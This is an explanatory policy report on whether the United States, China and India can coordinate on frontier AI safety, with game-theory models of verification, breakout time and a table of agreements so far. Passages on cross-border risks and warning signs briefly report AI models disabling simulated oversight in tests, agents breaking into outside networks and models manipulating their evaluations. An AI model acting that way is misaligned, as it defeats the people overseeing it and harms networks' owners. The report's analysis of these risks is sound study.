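# Coordinating on frontier AI safety with China and India: feasibility, trust and verification

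## Why rival governments would coordinate on frontier AI

Coordination on frontier AI safety means that two or more governments align how they handle the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. American and Chinese leaders first discussed the subject at a high level in 2023, in Woodside, California. President Xi Jinping appeared serious there about an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). By early December 2026 the United States and China had a regular dialogue and had agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, but they had published no limit on AI development that either could verify. Both treat AI as a source of economic and military strength, so an agreement between them has to last despite strong reasons to break it.

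### What frontier AI is and who builds it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas a narrow program can only do something like play chess or rank search results. The category has no fixed boundary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, defines frontier AI as "particularly capable" general-purpose AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a programme co-led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, also defines the term by capability and sets no threshold for size or computation. Such definitions are sensible for describing a changing field, but an inspector needs something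 measurable.

The usual candidate is compute, which means either the computing work used to train or run a model or the hardware that does it. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, step by step until the model captures patterns in a very large body of data. Engineers count computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a lawyers' summary of the expert survey.

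AI chips perform huge numbers of floating-point operations (FLOP) in parallel. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, performs roughly 10^15 a second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than 3,000 years on one H100 and almost four months on 10,000. Chips fall short of full speed in real runs, so developers use more of them or wait longer. This many chips fill data centres and draw a great deal of power, which makes them much easier to notice than a team of programmers.

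Developing a leading AI system from scratch also costs hundreds of millions of dollars, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates, and few countries have developers who can afford it. Of the twelve language models the report gives as examples, five come from Chinese companies, three from American ones, and the other four from Canada, France, South Korea and Switzerland. None comes from India. Although the list includes more Chinese models, the American ones lead, with the Chinese ones close behind.

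Copies of a trained model can travel much further than the chips. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Users can strip out its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them. The developer cannot recall the model, so a restriction that begins after publication comes too late for that model. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, note that Chinese developers release almost all their models openly and that the US government also encourages the practice.

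### The risks that cross borders

Loss of control is the most severe and most disputed of the cross-border risks. It means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible result. Others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, concluded that AI systems did not yet have those capabilities, although models had disabled simulated oversight mechanisms in laboratory tests. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, broke into outside computer networks. These incidents were real examples of milder forms of the problem, but they did not resolve the disagreement about the extreme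 forms.

The risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks is less speculative. In one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. It is still uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander regard this announcement as the turning point that brought Washington and Beijing back to talks.

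One concern is that AI models could give novices help with biological weapons that once required an expert. Models can supply expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices such help. It is hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds novices back. If an attack with an infectious agent succeeded, the disease could spread to countries that had no part in building the model.

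AI could cause military escalation between rival governments. An autonomous system could start a cyberattack or disable critical infrastructure, creating a crisis that neither side intended, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes. In the same piece, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. The affected state may be unable to tell whether an incident was deliberate, and it may have to respond before it knows.

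Governments rank these dangers differently. At the first formal talks, in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls, according to four participants who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Two years later, in Shenzhen, Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The World Internet Conference ranks misuse and crime, false information and failures of critical systems among the most pressing concerns, and finds the conditions for catastrophe too poorly understood for more than forward-looking assessment. Cybercrime and terrorism therefore look like a better basis for a first agreement than loss of control.

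### Why one state's caution is not enough

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, argues that for some risks, a state that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage and does little to reduce the danger. Its example is an AI system that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, or would escape control and cause damage worldwide, unless it was developed securely. If one country secures its system and another does not, the second country's system can still cause the damage.

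Suppose, for illustration, that two states each run an AI programme with a 10 per cent chance of causing a global disaster, and that the two risks are independent. The probability of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. If one state removes its own risk, the probability falls to 10 per cent. That state has cut the danger by almost half, but it bears the whole burden of doing so and has no say over the risk that remains.

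In a race to the bottom, competition drives each party to keep cutting its safety precautions to gain an advantage. Baker and colleagues saw signs of one by 2025, when lawmakers in both the United States and China appeared to be backing away from stricter proposals for fear of falling behind the other country. The pressure remained a year later. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). President Donald Trump said that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

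Shared danger gives rival governments a motive to coordinate without giving them a reason to believe each other, and their rivalry makes offers of joint restraint look suspicious. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Joe Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. They have some grounds for suspicion, since the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and tightened those restrictions again three days before the Shenzhen meeting of November 2026.

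### Trust and verification

Trust is the expectation, without proof, that another party will comply. It can rest on past conduct, on a judgement that the other side gains from compliance, or on acquaintance between leaders. Acquaintance is a weak basis for a long agreement. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but Trump had two years left in office.

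Verification means gathering evidence on whether another party is keeping to an agreed rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification tools as ways to give one party greater confidence in the other's compliance, usually by detecting violations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, adds the condition that both sides' most important secrets must stay safe. In AI, those secrets include model weights and code, which a rival could copy and use, so a method that exposed them would give the inspecting state the advantage that the inspected state fears losing.

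Verification can partly replace trust between rival governments because it reduces what a state can gain by cheating. Without checks, a state that secretly continues a banned training run keeps the advantage, and its rival may learn of the run only when the finished model appears. If checks are likely to expose the run early, the violator risks the agreement collapsing before it has gained much, and its rival can resume its own work before falling far behind. Neither state then has to believe in the other's good faith. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether its parties can determine each other's compliance.

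The substitution is only partial. Inspectors may confirm everything a state has reported about its AI chips and still miss a hidden data centre, so a scheme must cover undeclared compute as well as declared compute. Each side must also rely on the instruments and the people who read them. Even perfect evidence of compliance does not show that the rule was a good one. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train does not prove that it is safe. They add that many of the technical tools have yet to be built or seriously tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the opponent to plan for as a state that may spend billions of dollars on defeating the checks.

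### Three depths of coordination

The evidence a government needs depends on what it gives up. A confidence-building measure reduces misunderstanding without limiting what a state may do. The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is an example. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue around it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The channel forbids nothing, so there is no compliance to verify. Each side needs only enough trust to take a warning seriously and expect an honest answer, and it can keep protecting itself if the answer is false.

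Even this modest step requires domestic reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on the threshold at which one government notifies the other. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

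Parallel commitments, in which each state adopts similar safety measures at home without checking the other, go further because each state changes its own conduct. In November 2024 Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that neither leader's decision depended on the other's. The two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, not adherence to the policy. Such a commitment needs very little trust and no verification, since each government would want to keep it even if the other did not. It can therefore cover tests or safeguards that a government already finds worthwhile, but it cannot secure a sacrifice that makes sense only if the rival makes it too. In November 2026 Bessent described a wider understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed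 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes no method of checking it.

A mutual limit is a restriction that each state accepts on condition that the other does too. No such limit on frontier AI is in force between the United States and China, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one. It contains a full draft treaty under which the two countries would lead a coalition to halt the advance of AI toward systems far beyond human ability. The draft allows each country to gather its own evidence on the other, because a state that stopped while its rival secretly continued could fall behind in a technology that both regard as decisive. Trust alone is not enough, so verification has to be strong enough to reveal a breach while there is still time to respond.

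Specialists disagree on how far the present talks should go. Chris McGuire, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the dialogue should not be a negotiation, and that red lines or release restrictions could follow only after gradual confidence-building. Their case is persuasive for a first meeting between governments that distrust each other, but weaker as a long-term plan, because years of exchanging testing methods would still leave each side without evidence of what the other is building.

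### The questions a negotiator faces

Anyone drafting an agreement must first work out how much verification would make restraint rational for a state that expects its rival to cheat when it can. They must then establish what the United States, China and India have already agreed to, and which of those commitments are binding. Finally, they must decide whether an agreement could work without China, and whether India would add enough to justify including a third party.

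Once the parties are known, the negotiator can choose a rule, and should prefer one that outsiders can check over one that merely sounds strict. Checking it means examining the data centres that a state declares and searching for chips and buildings that it does not. The parties must work out how inspectors can do both without carrying off secrets, a problem on which arms control offers decades of experience. They also need a procedure for cases where an AI system causes harm across a border or one government suspects another of a breach. The negotiator needs these answers before judging which promises rival states could credibly make to each other.

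## How much checking an agreement between rivals needs

How much checking an agreement needs depends on what each government would do if it were certain that its rival had stopped. A government that would then stop too mainly needs reassurance, while one that would carry on in secret has to face a real chance of being caught. Game theorists call the first situation a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma.

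### Two models of the race

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's paper on pausing frontier AI, models two rival states in a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. The payoffs combine the chance of avoiding catastrophe, the value of controlling the technology and the cost of developing it. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

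| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If B pauses, A gets 2.5 by pausing and 3.2 by advancing. If B advances, A gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing. A therefore does better by advancing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Promises do not change these payoffs, so both advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

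The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each side most wants joint restraint but fears being the only one to hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma and apply it to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their payoffs, with A's again first, are as follows.

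| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now wants to do whatever B does. If q is A's estimate of the probability that B restrains, restraint gives A an expected payoff of 10q, while racing gives 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is better once q passes 1/9, about 11 per cent, which fits Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be far from perfect and still work. But this threshold is very sensitive to the payoff for restraining alone. If A's leaders expect that restraining alone would lead to subjugation, and score it at −50 instead of 0, they need to be about 86 per cent confident that B will restrain.

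Katzke and Futerman accept two premises of those who want to race, that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, but conclude that the race is a stag hunt. A rival facing such a project might attack before it was finished. The developer might lose control of the system, or the few people who controlled it might overthrow their own government. Winning alone would therefore be worth little. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts all those dangers, but a leader who expects to control the system and to finish before anyone attacks still faces a prisoner's dilemma.

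A government can race to build ASI out of fear alone, even if it doesn't hope to gain from it. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own ASI if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the consequences equally bad, so if it cares only about survival, it builds. If inspections lowered its estimate for China below 10 per cent, it would hold back.

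How a government behaves when it believes its rival has stopped or cannot compete would help show which model fits. If it kept racing, that would point to the prisoner's dilemma. It would point to the stag hunt if officials judged in internal assessments that winning alone would be dangerous for the winner, or if the government were willing to accept intrusive checks at home. Speeches are weaker evidence, because a government that planned to cheat would also praise joint restraint.

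The atomic bomb shows how mixed such evidence can be. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein's later remark, an example of a stag-hunt preference, that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. However, the American government tested the bomb after Germany had surrendered, though the United States was still at war with Japan.

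The amount of checking needed may also differ by subject. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This classification is a modelling choice, not a measurement of what governments want, but it is a sensible starting point. A negotiator who is unsure which game applies should design for the prisoner's dilemma, since checks that deter a cheat will also reassure a partner who is merely afraid.

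### The probability of detection

Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth R to a state, that undetected cheating is worth G, and that detected cheating costs it L. If p is the probability of detection, cheating has an expected value of (1 − p)G − pL. The state complies when R is at least as large:

R ≥ (1 − p)G − pL

Rearranging gives the lowest probability of detection that makes compliance rational:

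p ≥ (G − R) / (G + L)

With R = 4 and L = 5, the requirement rises quickly with the value of cheating.

| Value of undetected cheating (G) | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.91 |

Belief in a decisive AI advantage therefore raises the standard of proof, because G is the value that a government's leaders place on cheating, whether or not they are right about the technology. A leader who says publicly that the winner of the AI race wins everything gives the other side a reason to demand stricter checks on that leader's country. Several independent layers of evidence can together reach 0.91, so no single method has to.

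Heavier penalties can partly substitute for better detection. With G at 100, L would have to rise from 5 to 140 to bring the requirement back down to 0.40. The penalty must also be believable. NIPP (2026), in an American paper sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to call out violations or act seriously on them because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Suppose a government acts on only half the violations it detects, and the cheater keeps its gain in the other half. With G at 10 and L still at 5, the required detection probability doubles to 0.80. With G at 100 and the same L, it would have to exceed 1, so even perfect detection would not deter cheating. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which matter more as penalties grow.

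Gan's payoffs fit the same formula. Compliance is worth 2.5, undetected cheating 3.2, and a cheater who is caught still gets 1.0 from the renewed race, so L is −1.0. The threshold for deterrence is therefore a detection chance of 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. At that rate, a state that cheated anyway would still escape detection 68 per cent of the time, so protecting against a reckless rival takes much more reliable detection than deterring a calculating one.

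In Gan's model, holding the chance of a successful breach to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring as deterrence alone. The benefits of cooperation in the example would justify less than twice as much as deterrence needs, which gives roughly a 49 per cent chance of detecting a breach. A government that insisted on a 90 per cent chance of detection would find no agreement worth signing, even though a weaker one would deter its rival.

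### Breakout time

Detection helps only if it leaves the other side enough time to respond. Breakout time is the time from the start of a secret violation until the other side can no longer undo the cheater's advantage. Detecting the violation and responding to it must together take less time than this. If breakout takes 12 months and the other side needs two months to restart its own programme, it must detect the violation within ten. The p in the formula should count only detections that come in time.

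Gan models monitoring as a steady rate of discovery, m per month, so the probability of a discovery within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). In the main example, a rate of 0.032 gives the required 32 per cent over a 12-month window. The same rate gives only about 17 per cent over six months.

The time available to detect cheating also shrinks during a pause. Developers stop improving their models, but the stock of chips keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up faster. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. On that assumption, a follower that begins six months behind needs 12 months to reach the paused leader if it cheats at the outset, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheats after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would therefore find cheating in time if it began on the first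 day, but not if it began a year later.

With these inputs, monitoring would be worth its cost to both states until month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause. If it cost half as much, it would be worthwhile until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, it would never be worthwhile. With a two-month delay in responding, it would stop being worthwhile at month 10.9. Gan presents the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrative, so these dates don't predict how long a treaty would last. But the window shrinks because compute grows, and an agreement that also limited new chips would slow the shrinking.

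When rivals are close, there is less time to detect cheating. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but still trailed by six months, it could cheat and catch up with the frozen leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. American and Chinese AI models are already close in capability, although the two countries have different access to chips. Gan's model also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is valuable in itself. If only the final milestone mattered, the cheating follower in the main example would still lose, because the leader would restart and finish first.

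Extreme danger weakens deterrence. When Gan replaces the example's mild risks with those of the underlying scenario, a full race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather let a cheater proceed than resume racing. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research during the pause eventually makes the threat credible again, but the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Gan's result casts doubt on Katzke and Futerman's suggestion that the prospect of conflict may be enough to enforce an agreement, because a cheater may expect its frightened rival to do nothing.

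Faster checks relieve much of this pressure. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines compliance mechanisms built into AI chips, acknowledges that an agreement resting on verification alone could tempt a state to defect suddenly. But if verification worked almost in real time, that state would have to complete its decisive move very quickly, perhaps within hours. Few plausible ways to gain a lasting AI advantage are that fast, although nobody can rule one out for much more capable systems.

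### Transparency and security

Rivals often refuse monitoring that could make an agreement possible. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. An inspecting state with enough access to be reassured may also learn where the other side's weapons are, how well they work or whom it could recruit as a spy. It might then do better by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the agreement.

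In their model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. Monitoring must be good enough to deter secret arming, which they call the transparency requirement. It must also reveal little enough that the monitoring state would not prefer to attack or build up its own forces, which they call the security requirement. An agreement with inspections is possible only if some level of access meets both requirements.

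Suppose a state will accept inspections with up to a 70 per cent chance of detecting cheating, because anything more would expose too much. If cheating is worth 10 in the earlier formula, the required chance of detection is 40 per cent, well within that limit. If cheating is worth 100, the required chance is 91 per cent, which the state would not accept. So if states believe AI will be decisive, an agreement between them needs more access, and each side is probably also more protective of its secrets.

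Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. The states could increase monitoring as far as necessary, though it would never have to be perfect, and both would save the cost of an arms race. States should therefore look for checks that reveal compliance and little else, since these can succeed where more intrusive inspections would fail.

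Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States therefore never got the assurance it wanted, which contributed to the 2003 war. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in talks between the world wars and during the Cold War. Their cases cover almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, so the problem is serious, but the cases don't show how often domestic politics would have blocked a deal anyway.

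AI fits this theory awkwardly. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, say that control is hardest when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail for this reason. They are more hopeful about ASI, because building it would require exceptionally large data centres, which states could keep separate from the computers that run military AI. They accept that this advantage would shrink if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute.

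Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to harm a closed state more than an open one, since visitors may learn about its economy, its army or dissent within its government. That would make China the more reluctant host. But inspections would also be risky for the United States, because private American companies hold the model weights and research methods that a rival would most like to copy. Gan's calculations include only the money and effort spent on monitoring, so security losses on either side would shorten the agreement further.

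### What rivals learn about each other

Inspections may also show the rivals how close they are, and formal race models suggest that this can make them more reckless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely. Enmity, e, runs from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

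Information about capabilities has a large effect on the risk of disaster. For two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A leader that can see a close competitor behind it cuts its safety margin to stay in front. Halving the enmity reduces the 42 per cent to 23. More teams generally raise the risk, which is 60 per cent with five teams and no information.

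The model assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by allowing for luck. Their decisiveness parameter, m, sets how reliably a small lead in performance, k, produces victory:

Probability that state 1 wins = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

With a lead of 0.2, state 1 wins about 55 per cent of the time when m, the decisiveness of the race, is 1, and 98 per cent when m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are level cut back on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is safer than private information except in highly decisive races.

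Neither model includes a treaty or an inspector, so neither can be used to estimate how much checking is enough. Both are relevant to what inspectors should report. In a close race, it may be safer to report only that each side has stayed below a limit than to report in full how far each has progressed. It is hard to confirm compliance without revealing strength, because a count of a state's AI chips is evidence of the first and a fair guide to the second.

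Other models examine how a state that has fallen behind will behave. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This result does not cover intensely hostile rivals. *The IAEA Solution* (named for the International Atomic Energy Agency) examines a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can enforce itself, because each side loses something by leaving. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two states falls within a limited range. This kind of bargain raises R, the value of staying in, and so lowers the required detection probability.

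### Can a pact work without trust?

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow, formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), she proposes that the US and Chinese governments set aside their disputes over values, surveillance and military use and agree only on avoiding catastrophe. They would choose early warning signs in advance, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI performs by itself, growing attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, or unusual increases in compute. When those signs showed that danger was approaching faster than safeguards were being developed, specified kinds of development would slow or stop.

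She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" for compliance to be rational. This is the detection formula in words, and she is right as a matter of logic, because the formula has no term for goodwill. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base their draft superintelligence treaty on the same premise.

It is less clear whether the condition holds in practice, which depends largely on the warning signs. An outsider has some chance of noticing a surge in compute. But an inspector would need deep access to a company's work to learn how much research is being done by AI, or whether models are manipulating their tests. The trade-off between transparency and security makes that access the hardest to grant. Wagman herself notes that independent evaluators inside companies would not show Washington whether Beijing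 is complying.

Her timing creates another difficulty, because development would be slowed as systems approached dangerous capabilities, when the value of cheating would be near its highest and breakout time near its shortest. The parties would then need better and faster detection than at any earlier point. They could reduce the problem by installing the checks before the trigger and by setting the trigger well before the danger, though an early trigger would slow development that might have proved harmless.

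MacCarthy and Schonander prefer gradual confidence-building to negotiation. Their approach suits a stag hunt, where information about the other side's intentions can be enough to change a fearful government's choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, talks don't change the reward for cheating, so Wagman's approach is better. Her claim is most convincing for a limit that outsiders can observe, on development that neither government yet regards as decisive. Under a pact to stop just short of superintelligence, a government could do without trust in its rival's intentions only if it were very confident that it could detect a breach and respond in time.

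## What the United States, China and India have agreed so far

The United States, China and India have so far produced declarations, talks and a promised incident channel. No agreement between them limits the development of frontier AI, so none yet depends on the strong detection that such a limit would need. A text that both sides publish commits them more firmly than one official's account of a conversation, and it is easier to see whether a government attended a meeting than how its army makes decisions. The table lists what the governments promised, in what form, and how another party could tell whether they had complied.

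| Step | Promise | Who, of the three | Form | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Study frontier AI risks together and develop policies at home | All three | Joint political declaration | None |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | None beyond an exchange of views | US, China | Separate summaries | None needed |
| Lima affirmation, November 2024 | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | US, China | Matching official accounts | None |
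| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2025 | Create a new international body in Shanghai | China | Proposal | None |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | Annual expert reports and annual meetings | All three, as UN members | General Assembly resolution | None on states' conduct |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Hold government talks on AI | US, China | Chinese announcement | Whether talks take place |
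| Bessent-He talks, 20 September 2026 | None published; the US proposed an alert system | US, China | Official summaries | None needed |
| Washington summit, 25 September 2026 | Regular dialogue and an incident channel | US, China | Two parallel texts | Whether talks take place; none for unreported incidents |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November 2026 | Keep humans involved in major military decisions | US, China | Spoken account by Bessent | None |

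### Declarations and UN processes

The United States, China and India all signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in England, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The signatories agreed to identify the risks together and to develop policies at home, but accepted no limits on what they could build and no inspections. The declaration is a useful starting point because none of the three countries can easily claim to think the danger is imaginary. After that, even non-binding texts became harder to agree on. In Paris in February 2025, China and India endorsed the summit's closing statement, but the United States refused.

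The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024. The United States proposed the first, on safe and trustworthy AI systems outside the military, and China proposed the second, on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. Each country supported the other's resolution. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so they do not bind either government.

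In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two continuing processes, both limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity, who summarise research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other participants. Its first session is scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. The panel could give rivals a shared account of the science, which would help them choose rules, but it cannot enter data centres or demand companies' test results. The United States opposed the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

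China has also promoted a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and offered the city as its headquarters. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These partnerships may win support for Chinese positions at the UN, but they do little for verification between the two leading AI powers, because an organisation without the United States would have no right to examine American companies.

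The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and compare their methods. China and India were not among the ten founding members in November 2024 and had not joined by the end of 2025, although both had set up comparable bodies. Joining would give Chinese and Indian specialists practice in running the same tests as their American counterparts, but it would not oblige any country to let the others test its models.

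India has made only multilateral commitments like these. It has also endorsed political texts at the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in February 2026, and within BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. It has not taken part in the talks between the United States and China, which have produced the more specific promises.

### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials issued no joint statement after the Geneva talks of 14 May 2024. In separate summaries, the Americans said they had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. The two governments announced no second round of talks while Biden was in office.

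Six months later in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, which makes it the firmest bilateral commitment so far on military AI. It is also very narrow, because it leaves out the software that detects an attack, ranks targets or advises a commander. Outsiders could not confirm even this narrow promise, because satellite images of missile silos do not show who or what would authorise a launch.

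### From Beijing to Washington in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing during Trump's state visit from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after Trump left, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, announced that the leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date or agenda. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the visit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum run from Stanford University, were more cautious and called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain.

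The meeting took place four months after the announcement. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would discuss the risks of frontier models and the tensions from competing over them. These would be the first such talks under Trump. Asia Times also expected intellectual property protection to be high on the agenda, but the Chinese list of results from the September summit does not mention it.

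Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met on 20 September, during economic talks that also covered tariffs and investment. China's commerce ministry counted their AI discussion as the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the discussion "candid, in-depth and constructive", a standard diplomatic phrase. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

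Placing AI within the trade talks had an advantage because the negotiators already met regularly and reported to their leaders. This probably helps explain why a proposal discussed on a Sunday could become a summit result by the following Friday. But this arrangement also ties the AI talks to the trade relationship, so a tariff dispute could interrupt them. Trade negotiators can agree that a channel should exist, but they would need AI specialists to decide what a warning should contain.

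### Two texts for one dialogue

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results late on the Friday night (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's version followed on Saturday in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of eight items. The passages on AI in the two accounts are nearly the same.

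| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
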